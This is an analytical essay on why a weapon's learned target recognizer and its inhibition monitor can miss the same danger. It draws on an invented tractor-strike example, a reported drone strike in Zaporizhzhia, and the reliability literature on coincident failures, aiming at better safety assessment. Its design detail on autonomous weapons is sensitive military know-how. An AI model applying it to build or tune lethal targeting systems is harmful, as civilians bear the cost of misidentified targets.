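# Shared Blind Spots Between Weapon Target Recognizers and Their Inhibition Monitors

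## How a recognizer and its monitor can miss the same danger

The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects a target and applies force to it without human intervention. According to Outlook India, such weapons usually compare sensor readings of heat, movement, shape or speed with a predefined target profile. When a neural network makes the comparison, it learns the profile from example images instead of using one written by an engineer, and its makers find out how good the profile is by testing.

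The *recognizer* is the learned component that decides from sensor data whether an object is a target of the intended type. Because recognizers make mistakes, a designer may add an *inhibition monitor* ("monitor"), a component that can withhold an engagement but cannot start one. It cannot nominate an object, change a label or relax the recognizer's threshold. The direct harm from a broken monitor is therefore limited to blocking engagements that should have gone ahead or allowing ones the recognizer would have made anyway. The indirect harm may be larger, because people may use a monitored recognizer in places where they would never have trusted it alone.

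A monitor can be trusted only if it tends to inhibit when the recognizer is wrong. If both components were trained on the same images or use the same camera, a gap in those images or in the camera's input can mislead the recognizer and leave the monitor with nothing unusual to detect.

### What a confidence score measures

An object detector, the common form of recognizer for images, gives each object it finds a bounding box, a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Software then discards every detection that scores below a threshold. Designers commonly pick the threshold that best balances wrong detections against missed objects. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) arrived at a threshold of 0.695 for a detector that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft.

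The network calculates its score from the image's pixels and from weights fixed during training. Training raised the score on images of the target and lowered it on the other images in the set, and an object that belongs to neither group gets a score that depends on its resemblance to them. A score of 0.95 therefore does not establish a 95% probability that the object is a target. Dario and colleagues point out that neural networks are often overconfident when they are wrong.

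Even a score that was reliable in tests stays reliable only for a similar mix of scenes. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a recognizer nominates 95 of every 100 armoured vehicles and 2 of every 100 tractors, always with a score above 0.9. On a test range with equal numbers of each, 95 of every 97 nominations are right. Over farmland with a hundred tractors for each armoured vehicle, the same recognizer makes about two wrong nominations for every right one, but the scores are as high as before because the calculation doesn't account for the change in surroundings.

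High confidence therefore cannot replace *validated conditions*, the surroundings, targets, backgrounds and sensor states for which someone has shown the recognizer's performance. These can differ from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the makers intend the system to work. The training data may also cover parts of the ODD poorly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD, while a rare sign that appears in only a few training images is inside it, but the network may never learn that rare sign. The network can also fail to learn a particular sign because its makers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score at the expense of that sign. A driver who knows only that the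 car is in Europe, in daylight, on a dry road, cannot tell when it is about to meet a sign the network failed to learn for either reason.

The mismatch between data and declared domain can be large even in careful work. Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 training images of a public runway dataset against the landing geometry they had declared, and only 7,868, about 64%, fell inside it.

### Three kinds of monitor

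Classical safety monitors compare measured quantities with limits that experts specified, which works when a sensor can measure the relevant state. Dario and colleagues note that there is no straightforward alternative to a neural network for a task like finding an object in an image. A monitor therefore has no simple independent way to work out the right answer. For this reason, many monitors for such systems also learn from data, and the most readily available data are the recognizer's own training images.

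Dario and colleagues sort monitors by what they examine, and they built one of each kind for the runway detector. A *condition monitor* checks whether stated operating conditions hold (called ODD monitoring in the literature). Theirs uses the aircraft's position and attitude rather than the image's pixels. Satellite navigation and inertial sensors could supply both measurements in flight. The monitor rejects the image if the aircraft is outside the declared approach, for instance more than 3 nautical miles out or rolled more than 10 degrees.

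A *novelty monitor* checks whether an input resembles the training data (out-of-distribution, or OOD, detection). The runway version measures four properties of each image, including its brightness and how many edges it has, and rejects the image if any value falls at the far extremes of the training data.

An *error predictor* estimates whether a particular model is wrong on a given input (out-of-model-scope, or OMS, detection). For the runway detector, Dario and colleagues recorded the network's internal values for correct detections. In operation, the monitor rejects a detection whose values fall outside the recorded ranges.

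The research literature uses these labels loosely. Many methods that their inventors call OOD detection take their readings from inside the recognizer, and Dario and colleagues class them as error predictors. Such a monitor is less independent because it works on material that the recognizer has already processed. When the researchers added the strongest of three levels of random noise to the runway images, the detector went wrong on 82% of them, and the error predictor stopped fewer than 6% of those errors. The noise had disrupted the network that supplied the monitor's input.

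### A tractor on cold ground

In this invented example, a loitering munition carries an infrared camera, which records the heat that surfaces give off. The munition is a small aircraft that circles over an area until its sensor finds something to attack. Its recognizer learned to find armoured vehicles from several thousand infrared images, most of them taken during winter trials, with engines running and frozen ground in the background. Its novelty monitor learned from the same images. None of them show a tractor, because nobody drove one across the trial range.

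A farmer starts a tractor at the edge of a field before dawn. In a munition's infrared image, the engine is a bright patch, the wheels and exhaust are a little dimmer, and the ground is almost black. The tractor covers a few dozen pixels at that distance.

In the recognizer's training set, a compact hot block of this size on dark ground was almost always an armoured vehicle, so training never penalised the network for relying on that pattern alone. The recognizer draws a box round the tractor and labels it an armoured vehicle with a score of 0.93, above the threshold of 0.80. This is a *recognizer error*, meaning that the recognizer has nominated an object that is not a valid target.

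To decide whether to permit or inhibit the engagement, the monitor measures how far the image is from what it retained from training. Every value falls well within the usual range, because a single hot object on cold ground is about the most common thing in its training set. The monitor permits the engagement, which makes this a *monitor miss*, and the munition dives on the tractor. Neither component has broken down in the ordinary sense, and an engineer who replayed the logs would find normal readings from both.

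A novelty monitor can miss the tractor, even though it is new in content, because the quantities the monitor measures place it among the armoured vehicles. Dario and colleagues separate changes in the form of the data, such as different light or a degraded sensor, from changes in content, such as an unfamiliar class of object, and they judge the changes in content harder to detect. The tractor may count as "in distribution" for one monitor and not for another, depending on what each measures.

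A different type of monitor might not have saved the tractor. Ground temperature, time of day and altitude were all within the limits of a condition monitor that checked them, so it would have inhibited only if someone had also thought to exclude farmland. An error predictor would have needed the recognizer's internal values for the tractor to differ from its values for a real armoured vehicle. They may have differed, but not if the network had learned nothing finer than a hot block on dark ground.

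### Counting the outcomes

The munition's encounter with the tractor is one *opportunity*, meaning one occasion on which the recognizer judges an object and the monitor must permit or inhibit. Failures are best counted per opportunity. The camera may have delivered two hundred frames of the tractor during the approach, but if the monitor had only one decision to make, those frames are one opportunity, and scoring each separately would make the encounter appear to provide much more evidence than it does.

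Each nomination then has one of four outcomes.

| | Monitor permits | Monitor inhibits |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination is correct | Engagement of a valid target | False inhibition |
| Nomination is wrong | Joint failure | Recognizer error stopped |

A *joint failure* occurs when the recognizer makes an error and the monitor misses it on the same opportunity, as with the tractor. A *false inhibition* occurs when the monitor blocks an engagement that would have been correct. The second term can be slightly misleading, because a recognizer is sometimes correct outside its validated conditions. A monitor that blocks the engagement there is working as designed, but the block still counts as a false inhibition.

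*Coverage* is the share of recognizer errors that the monitor stops, and the *conditional miss rate* is the share it lets through. If a recognizer makes 50 errors in a trial and the monitor stops 40, coverage is 80% and the conditional miss rate is 20%. Because both measures count only the recognizer's errors, a monitor can perform very well on a test set as a whole and still have poor coverage. Its performance on those errors largely determines how much protection it adds.

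Two components can fail together by coincidence, but the tractor case was a *common-cause failure*, in which both failures trace back to one cause. Here the cause was the absence of farm machinery from a shared set of images. The failure was also *common-mode*, meaning that the components failed in the same way, since both treated the tractor as a familiar scene. Components can also fail in different ways from the same cause. For example, a voltage drop could stop the monitor's processor and make the recognizer mislabel a shed, in a weapon that treats the lack of a signal from the monitor as permission.

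### When the monitor succeeds

On another morning, ice on the same munition's camera window badly blurs every image. A warm generator beside a barn appears as a soft bright smear, and the recognizer labels it an armoured vehicle with a score of 0.88. Because all the training images were sharp, the monitor's distance measure far exceeds its limit, so the monitor inhibits the attack and the munition keeps circling. The recognizer was as wrong about the generator as it was about the tractor, but this time the ice that caused the error also changed the image in a way the monitor could measure.

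The runway experiment shows the same contrast in real measurements, though its errors include missed and badly placed runways as well as false detections. The detector was wrong on about 20% of the 2,212 test images without added corruption, and the novelty monitor stopped about a fifth of those errors. When Dario and colleagues put the same images out of focus, the monitor stopped every error at the medium and strong levels of blur.

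The monitor caught every error by rejecting every image. At the medium blur level, the detector was still right on 58% of the images, and the monitor blocked those too. Switching the weapon off would also give full coverage, so coverage means little unless false inhibitions are reported with it. Other kinds of blur can be harder to catch. With medium-strength frosted-glass blur, the detector was wrong on 39% of images, and the novelty monitor stopped fewer than one in six of those errors. An iced window might resemble either kind of blur.

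### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone came down beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front, and killed three people. The New York Times investigated the strike using the work of Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators, and reported on 24 August that the drone's own software had picked the object to attack.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, describes drones with cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, a group of about six that transmitted no radio signals, and Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers in the wreckage. Ukrainian officials said that a module was unencrypted, and that specialists could view its terrain images and read code showing which kinds of target the drone had learned to attack. The newspaper's reporters saw two wrecks and photographed the module in each. Meduza points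 out that the wreck of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

The account of what happened in the last seconds is inferred from these findings. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that operators sent the drone towards the petrol station without designating a target, and that the software "most likely" chose the propane tanks. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* cautions that a missing antenna would not by itself prove that the software chose the target, because a drone can also fly a preset route. The case for autonomous choice therefore rests mainly on the code, which Ukrainian specialists have read but outsiders have not. Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed it.

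According to Hindustan Times, the drone missed and struck the wall of an apartment building. The software may have identified the tanks as intended before the flight went wrong, so the deaths do not show a recognizer error either. Neither Meduza nor Hindustan Times mentions an inhibition monitor on board, and the strike is no evidence of how monitors perform.

In the arrangement that the Russian and Ukrainian armies both use routinely, an operator picks the target and software only holds the lock during the final approach, so a person does the recognizing. The drones used in the Zaporizhzhia strike had no link through which a person could pick the target or call off the attack. On a drone of this kind, any check on the recognizer after launch has to be on board. Their use apparently went beyond a single experiment. Three days before the strike, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous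 AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026) quoted an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister who said that Russia was using them there en masse.

Rzeczpospolita also quotes Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, who judged that the software was trained in virtual reality. If he is right, the recognizer learned to identify propane tanks from simulated images. A designer adding a novelty monitor to such a drone could readily train it on the same images, but then the monitor's training would have the same gaps as the recognizer's.

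## Calculating what a monitor adds when failures coincide

Suppose a recognizer makes an error on about 2% of opportunities and its monitor misses on about 5%. Multiplying the two rates gives about one joint failure in a thousand opportunities, which would make the monitor look very effective. The multiplication is valid only if a recognizer error leaves the chance of a monitor miss unchanged. It would have badly underestimated joint failures for the tractor on cold ground, where one hot patch misled both components.

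### The joint failure formula

R denotes a recognizer error and M a monitor miss. To measure how often M happens, an assessor has to know when the monitor should have inhibited. The calculations in this section concern opportunities outside the validated conditions, where the monitor should always inhibit, so every permission counts as a miss even if the recognizer was right.

A variable can represent each kind of failure, with a value of 1 on opportunities where the failure happens and 0 on the rest. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) treats the errors of redundant neural networks this way. Over many opportunities, the average of the recognizer's variable is its error rate, p(R), and the average of the monitor's variable is its miss rate, p(M). The product of the two variables is 1 only when both failures happen, so its average is the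 probability of joint failure, p(R and M).

The *covariance* of the two failures is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, which here is p(R and M) − p(R)p(M). It is zero if the failures are independent, positive if they tend to coincide and negative if they tend to fall on different opportunities. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of both variables gives the correlation, ρ (the Greek letter rho). A variable that takes only the values 0 and 1 has a variance of p(1−p), and its standard deviation is the square root of that. Rearranging gives

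p(R and M) = p(R)p(M) + ρ√[p(R)(1−p(R))p(M)(1−p(M))]

The term p(R)p(M) is the rate at which the failures would coincide if they were independent. The term after the plus sign corrects for dependence and is zero when ρ is zero.

The formula is exact, but ρ is awkward to interpret. With an error rate of 2.09% and a miss rate of 4.9%, joint failures cannot exceed 2.09% of opportunities, because each one includes a recognizer error. At that limit, the monitor stops none of the recognizer's errors, yet ρ is only 0.64. A reader who assumes ρ can reach 1 would mistake this for a moderate correlation.

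The effect of a given ρ also depends on the error rates. With ρ at 0.1, a monitor with a 4.9% miss rate lets through about 20% of the errors of a recognizer that is wrong on 2.09% of opportunities. If the recognizer is wrong on only 0.1% of opportunities, the same monitor lets through 73% of its errors at the same ρ. A correlation measured on one pair of components is therefore of little use for assessing another pair.

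The conditional miss rate, p(M given R), has neither problem. It equals p(R and M) divided by p(R), so

p(R and M) = p(R) × p(M given R)

An assessor can multiply the recognizer's error rate by the monitor's conditional miss rate to get the rate at which wrong nominations pass the monitor. To measure the conditional miss rate, the assessor collects the recognizer's errors, runs the monitor on them and calculates the fraction it permits.

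### Easy and hard opportunities

Failures can be dependent even when neither component influences the other and they share no parts. In an example with invented figures, 90% of the opportunities outside the validated conditions are easy and 10% are hard. On an easy opportunity, the recognizer errs with probability 0.001 and the monitor misses with probability 0.01. On a hard one, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4. Within each kind, the failures are independent, so the chance of a joint failure on a hard opportunity is 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.08.

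The expected counts for 100,000 opportunities are as follows.

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Recognizer errors | 90 | 2,000 | 2,090 |
| Monitor misses | 900 | 4,000 | 4,900 |
| Joint failures | 1 | 800 | 801 |

The overall failure rates are p(R) = 0.0209 for the recognizer and p(M) = 0.049 for the monitor. If the failures were independent, the joint rate would be the product of these, about 0.0010, or 102 joint failures. The table has 801, a rate of about 0.0080. The monitor therefore misses 801 of the 2,090 recognizer errors, about 38%, and ρ is about 0.23. An assessor who assumed independence would have expected the monitor to stop 95% of recognizer errors, but it stops 62%.

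The gap arises because 2,000 of the 2,090 recognizer errors fall on hard opportunities, where the monitor misses 40% of the time. Its low miss rate on easy opportunities largely determines p(M) but has almost no effect on how many recognizer errors it catches.

Improving the monitor on hard opportunities therefore prevents more joint failures than improving it on easy ones. Making it perfect on easy opportunities would lower its overall miss rate from 4.9% to 4.0%, but would prevent only about one joint failure per 100,000 opportunities. Halving its miss rate on hard opportunities would prevent 400 per 100,000.

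It also affects how to read a trial. Suppose only 1% of the opportunities in a trial are hard. The monitor's overall miss rate is then 1.4%, which looks very good, but its conditional miss rate is still 27%.

Even the 38% depends on the generous assumption that failures are independent once the kind of opportunity is known. The label "hard" is coarse, and might cover tractors, on which both components fail, as well as burnt-out cars, on which only one does. If the monitor missed every recognizer error on a hard opportunity, the rates in each column would not change, but the conditional miss rate would be about 96%.

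### Why separate development does not give independence

The mathematics of varying difficulty comes from software engineering, where it grew out of N-version programming. In this method, several teams write a program to the same specification, all the versions run together, and a vote decides the output. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the proposal dates from 1978, and cost was a major obstacle until language models made extra versions cheap enough for people to start experimenting again. Proponents hoped that teams working separately would make different mistakes.

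Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, granted the teams complete independence and worked out what follows. Imagine all the programs that programmers might write to the specification. For a given input x, let θ(x) (theta) be the proportion of those programs that would fail on x. Now pick two programs at random, without letting the choice of one affect the choice of the other. The chance that both fail on x is θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over the inputs that arise in use gives

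p(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If failures were independent, the probability that both programs fail would equal the squared average. A variance cannot be negative, so two independently developed programs fail together at least that often, and exactly that often only if every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee thought equal difficulty unlikely in most applications.

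They illustrate the result with two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, under another with probability 0.6, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the coins were independent, the probability of two tails would be 0.25. It is actually 0.26, the average of 0.16 and 0.36.

The coins are nearly independent because the two conditions are so alike. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give a contrived example in which the conditions differ much more in difficulty. Of five possible inputs, one arises 99% of the time, and every program handles it correctly. On each of the other four, a randomly chosen program fails with a probability between 0.1 and 0.7. Such a program fails on only 0.58% of inputs overall, but two of them fail together on 0.37% of inputs.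 Independence would predict 0.0034%, less than a hundredth of that. A low failure rate therefore does not make independence more likely, because a component's few failures may all occur on inputs that are hard for every component.

Hughes published a matching hardware model in 1987, apparently without knowing of Eckhardt and Lee's. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, explains the reasoning with an emergency cooling system that has two similar pumps and needs only one. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably stressful for pumps of that type, so the other is more likely than usual to fail as well. Similarly, a recognizer error is evidence that the opportunity is hard, and a monitor that tends to fail on the same opportunities is then less reliable than usual.

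Adding more components helps less than independence predicts. If versions each fail on an average of 2 inputs in 10,000 and fail independently, a voting system needs five of them to bring its failure rate below one in a billion. Eckhardt and Lee found that it needed seventeen under a spread of difficulty they considered reasonable. Suppose a designer also adds a second monitor with the same easy and hard miss rates as the one in the table. Independence predicts that all three components will fail together 5 times per 100,000 opportunities, but the actual number is 320.

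The model describes an average over all the pairs of programs that might exist, so it cannot predict how one particular pair will behave. Littlewood and colleagues add that nobody is likely to be able to estimate θ(x) for a new project, since that would take many independently developed programs. An assessor can use the model to reject the argument that failure probabilities may be multiplied because separate teams built the programs, but the conditional miss rate of the actual recognizer and monitor still has to be measured.

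### Components with different hard cases

Eckhardt and Lee's two programs do the same job, and one θ(x) describes both. A recognizer and a monitor do different jobs, so an opportunity can be hard for one and easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams build by deliberately different methods, for example with different programming languages or testing regimes. Each method has its own difficulty function, θA(x) for method A and θB(x) for method B, and

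p(both fail) = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance replaces the variance and, unlike a variance, can be negative. It is negative when inputs that are hard under method A tend to be easy under method B, and the two programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

The easy and hard opportunities in the table are a case of this model, with one difficulty function for the recognizer and another for the monitor. When there are only two kinds of opportunity, the covariance is the product of their shares and of the two differences in difficulty:

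0.9 × 0.1 × (0.2 − 0.001) × (0.4 − 0.01) = 0.0070

This is the amount by which the true joint rate of 0.0080 exceeds the independent rate of 0.0010. If either bracket were zero, the covariance would be zero too. To avoid the dependence, a monitor therefore only needs to be no worse on hard opportunities than on easy ones.

Consider a cruder monitor that misses 20% of the time on every opportunity, easy or hard. Its overall miss rate is four times that of the monitor in the table, and a buyer who compared the two on p(M) would reject it. It would allow 418 joint failures per 100,000 opportunities where the other allows 801. (The buyer would still have to compare the false inhibitions, which none of these figures include.)

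A monitor with the opposite pattern of difficulty does better still. If it misses 5.3% of easy opportunities and 1.3% of hard ones, its overall miss rate is again 4.9%, but its conditional miss rate is 1.5%. About 31 joint failures remain, compared with the 102 that would be expected if the failures were independent.

The out-of-focus runway images of Dario and colleagues come close to this pattern, since the blur that made the detector err more often also made the novelty monitor reject all of them. A designer can often produce negative covariance by making the monitor reject inputs that are hard for the recognizer, but this also causes more false inhibitions.

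Littlewood and Miller claim only that two versions could in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent, and Littlewood thinks, in his 1996 paper, that the covariance will probably not be negative in practice. He argues that, other things being equal, deliberately different designs do better than two designs drawn from the same pool, even when the covariance stays positive. But different jobs are weak evidence that a recognizer and a monitor find different cases hard. The tractor was hard for both components, although one classified objects and the other only checked for novelty.

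### Twenty-seven programs for one launch decision

In the best-known test of the independence assumption, Knight and Leveson had students write the decision logic for a simple anti-missile system (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, 1986). The program reads simulated radar reflections, decides whether they come from a threat and, if so, signals the launch of an interceptor.

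Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version from the same specification, with instructions not to discuss the work. Every program had to pass 200 random acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson generated a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter the same faults out of all of them. They then ran the 27 programs on one million random test cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already been tested on several million cases.

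Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. But more than one program failed on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would imply fewer than 130 cases with multiple failures, about a tenth of the actual number. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have rejected independence at the 99% level.

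An assessor could also use their counts of shared failures to calculate what a monitor adds. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 cases. Version 20, from Irvine, failed on 936, including all 323 of those. Version 20 failed on only 0.09% of cases overall, but as a check on version 8 it would have caught none of version 8's failures. The correlation between the two versions' failures is about 0.59. Version 24, also from Irvine, failed on 260 cases and shared none of them with any Virginia program, which is close to what chance would give. All three programmers worked from the same specification under the same rules, so an assessor could not have used the rules to decide which pair to trust.

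Some of the overlap came from shared misunderstandings. The specification required a check for whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One of the affected programs failed on 231 cases and another on 37, and the first also failed on all 37 of those. But programs with the same fault did not always fail together. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This mistake causes failures only in borderline cases, and it made more than one of the four fail together on just eight occasions.

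Redundancy still helped on average in the experiment. Littlewood and colleagues point out that when Knight and Leveson calculated the reliability of every possible trio of programs under a two-out-of-three vote, the trios were on average ten times as reliable as single programs. But some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, criticized the experiment, as did his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that the student programmers had worked casually, with no required development method, that 200 acceptance tests were far too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity among the programs. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. He and Lyu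 cited a UCLA study in which the 82 faults that teams removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed on an average of 0.07% of cases, compared with 27% in an earlier experiment by Kelly. They conceded that the comparison might be unfair because Kelly may have picked difficult inputs. The 200 tests, they said, were only an entry check, run after the students had done their own testing. They also argued that the UCLA study had itself limited diversity, because its 64-page specification prescribed algorithms in detail, while theirs described only what the program had to do.

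Their most useful reply, about the 82 faults, is that counting identical faults does not measure how often failures coincide. Two programs can fail on the same input because of quite different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code. Knight and Leveson found no sign that the UCLA group had tested for independence. In a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, a team that included Kelly did test for independence and also rejected it.

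The reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence. The doubt about students and small programs remains, but it applies equally to the critics' experiments, and Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence fails for the problem they set. Anyone who wants to multiply failure probabilities must still show that the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to justify assuming it. Trained networks call for further caution, since Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations close to 0.60 even between their most diverse image classifiers.

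### The beta factor

Engineers who build redundant hardware faced the same problem long before anyone trained a recognizer, and they often handle it with a single number, the *beta factor* (β). Each redundant unit, such as one of two cooling pumps, is called a channel. Littlewood defines β as the probability that, if one channel fails, the others have also failed from a common cause.

Suppose that two identical channels each fail with probability p. In the usual model, a share β of those failures comes from causes that disable both channels, and the rest occur independently, so

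p(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With p at 0.001 and β at 0.1, the probability that both channels fail is about 0.0001, a hundred times the 0.000001 that independence would give. When p is small, the squared term is negligible, so the second channel cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 1/β, however reliable the channels are.

Bourne, Edwards and colleagues (1981), whose work on hardware Littlewood cites, had some data for values of β between 0.07 and 0.4. They considered a system that needs two of its three components to work and may fail no more than once in a thousand demands. If the components failed independently, each could fail up to 18 times in a thousand. Allowing for common causes, they put the limit at about 5 in a thousand.

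A β from this range may not fit a recognizer and its monitor. For the pair in the table, a β of 0.07 would imply that under 12% of errors get through, even with chance coincidences added, but the real share is 38%. A β of 0.4 would have come close, but only because of the figures chosen for the example. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the corresponding share ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the pair.

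The hardware figures describe physical components, which can fail under conditions they previously survived. Small differences between two pumps of the same design may decide whether both fail under the same stress. A trained network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input, so an image that misleads both the recognizer and the monitor will mislead both every time. The number of such images depends on the two systems' training data and what they measure, and records of pump failures contain no information about either.

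The model also assumes that the channels are alike. In the table, the monitor misses 38% of the recognizer's errors, while the recognizer errs on only 16% of the monitor's misses. No single β can equal both conditional failure rates, and an assessor needs the 38% to calculate what the monitor adds.

Littlewood questions whether β stays constant as the components improve. A constant β would mean that whatever removes ordinary failures removes common ones in the same proportion. He suggests that common faults may be of a different kind, so that their share grows as the channels get better, but he found little hard evidence either way.

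For learned components, the share could grow as the recognizer improves. Suppose that an earlier version of the recognizer in the table erred on 2% of easy opportunities, and that its makers reduced this to 0.1% by training it on more images of the kind they already had. Its overall error rate would fall from 3.8% to 2.1%. The hard opportunities would remain as hard for both components, so joint failures would barely fall, from 818 to 801 per 100,000 opportunities. The conditional miss rate would therefore rise from 22% to 38%, even with the same monitor.

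## Tracing what the recognizer and the monitor share

A conditional miss rate measured in a trial covers only the kinds of error that occurred in that trial. If nobody drove a tractor across the range, the trial cannot show that both components fail on tractors. An assessor therefore also needs a *dependence analysis*, a systematic search for anything that could make the recognizer and the monitor fail on the same opportunity. The test team can use the results to choose cases, and a designer can use them to decide, before anyone trains a network, what to separate.

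### Ten links to check

The assessor follows the data from the scene to the engagement decision, then examines the documents, hardware and people behind the recognizer and the monitor. Wherever both depend on the same thing, the assessor works out how a fault in it would affect each.

| Link | What a shared fault looks like | What reveals it | What removes or reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene and physical signature | A harmless object gives off the same heat pattern as a target | A list of look-alikes, with trial images of each | A monitor that measures another property of the object |
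| Sensor and line of sight | Ice, glare or smoke spoils the only image | Wiring diagram; bench tests with the sensor blocked or blurred | A second sensor with its own window and viewpoint |
| Preprocessing | Software crops or rescales away the detail that separates two objects | Data-flow diagram; comparison of raw and processed images | Raw data for the monitor, handled by separate code |
| Training images | Neither set shows a certain object, season or background | Image counts by category; collection records; trials with objects absent from both sets | A new collection plan that starts from the missing cases |
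| Labels | Annotators gave the same wrong name to one kind of object | Blind relabelling of a sample; the annotators' instructions | Separate annotators; labels taken from trial records |
| Pretrained network | Both components inherit weights that barely respond to a certain difference | Model records; pairs of look-alikes that produce nearly equal internal values | A monitor that does not use that network |
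| Specification of valid conditions | The document never mentions farmland, so nobody collects or excludes it | Review by people who know the area; comparison with incident reports | A second hazard analysis by another group |
| Target library | An outdated entry still matches a vehicle that civilians now drive | Version history; comparison with current intelligence | A separate source for the monitor; expiry dates on entries |
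| Computer and timing | An overloaded processor gives both components an old frame | Time stamps; tests with deliberate overload and power loss | Separate processor, clock and power; inhibition when the monitor falls silent |
| Development team | The same engineers build one mistaken assumption into both | Staff lists; a written record of assumptions | A separate team for the monitor and independent testers |

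A *pretrained network* has already been trained on a large general collection of images. Developers often start from one because they then need fewer images of their own. If the recognizer and the monitor start from the same pretrained network, training them further on separate images may not restore a distinction that the first training never required. The *target library* is the stored set of descriptions of objects the weapon may attack.

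Preprocessing faults can be mundane. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a module that works in Celsius inside a system that expects Fahrenheit. If a recognizer used the temperature from that module to correct its image and a monitor compared it with a limit, both would use the same wrong number.

Some of the remedies reduce dependence without ending it. Engineers can often stop a hardware or software fault from spreading between components, but shared failures are harder to prevent when nothing has broken and the components perform badly in the same conditions. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), using sensors that work on different principles can often minimize the influence of common factors in that case, but cannot remove it entirely.

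### Which links let the tractor through

In the infrared example, the recognizer and its novelty monitor shared most of these links, but only some contributed to the failure. To find out which, an assessor can imagine giving the monitor its own version of one link at a time and ask whether the monitor would then have inhibited.

A separate processor would have made no difference, because the logs showed normal readings. A second infrared camera of the same type would not have helped either, because the first had delivered a good image of a hot engine on cold ground. Mislabeling was not the cause, because the labeled data contained no tractors.

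Preprocessing might have mattered. If software stretched the contrast of every image until the coldest pixel was black and the hottest was white, a warm tractor would look as bright as a much hotter armoured vehicle. A monitor with access to the raw temperatures might have told the two vehicles apart.

The shared training images are the obvious possible cause of the blind spot, but a separate set would not necessarily have removed it. A second team working on the same range in the same winter would have collected no images of tractors either. Hodge and colleagues point out that some data are too expensive or too dangerous to collect, and two teams facing the same costs and dangers may leave out the same cases.

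If the second team had recorded tractors at a farm, a novelty monitor trained on its images would have been *more* likely to permit the engagement, because tractors would be familiar. The new images could help train the recognizer not to target tractors, or train a monitor that learns from labelled examples of what to reject. But a novelty monitor has to be based on what the recognizer was trained on, so a designer cannot fully separate the two at this link.

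The specification did not mention farmland either. The people who wrote it may well have planned the winter trials too, and if so, the missing images and the missing exclusion both come from one planning decision. An assessor who traced the problem only as far as the training set might recommend adding a condition monitor, which would have the same omission.

### Common mode analysis in aviation

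Aircraft engineers have a formal version of this search, called common mode analysis. The rules for large aircraft do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, so designers rely on redundant components and have to show that one cause cannot disable them all. The purpose of the analysis, according to *Methodology for the Common Mode Analysis* (2007), is to provide evidence that failures assumed to be independent really are.

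ARP4761A, a recommended practice from the engineering body SAE, sets out the method in its Appendix M. Analysts first list the "independence principles", the places where the safety argument relies on two things failing independently. They then adapt a general questionnaire about common causes of failure to the project, work through it for each principle, and record the possible effects and what would limit them.

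In *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*, the civil aviation authorities of Brazil (ANAC), the European Union (EASA), the United States (FAA) and Canada (TCCA) judged that this practice gives limited guidance on common mode errors. Their report, from a working group that met until April 2025, focuses on development errors, which are mistakes in requirements, design or implementation. They want applicants to identify every place where one such mistake could invalidate an assumption of independence and lead to a catastrophe. Applicants must then state which mistakes the existing protection covers and justify any remaining exposure.

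Much of their advice also applies to a weapon's monitor. A difference between two components protects only against the errors it addresses. Using two compilers, for example, protects against compiler errors but not against a mistake in the source code or the requirements. Writing the same requirement in two formats does not produce two independent functions. A monitor protects against a development error only if that error cannot also affect the monitor or its response.

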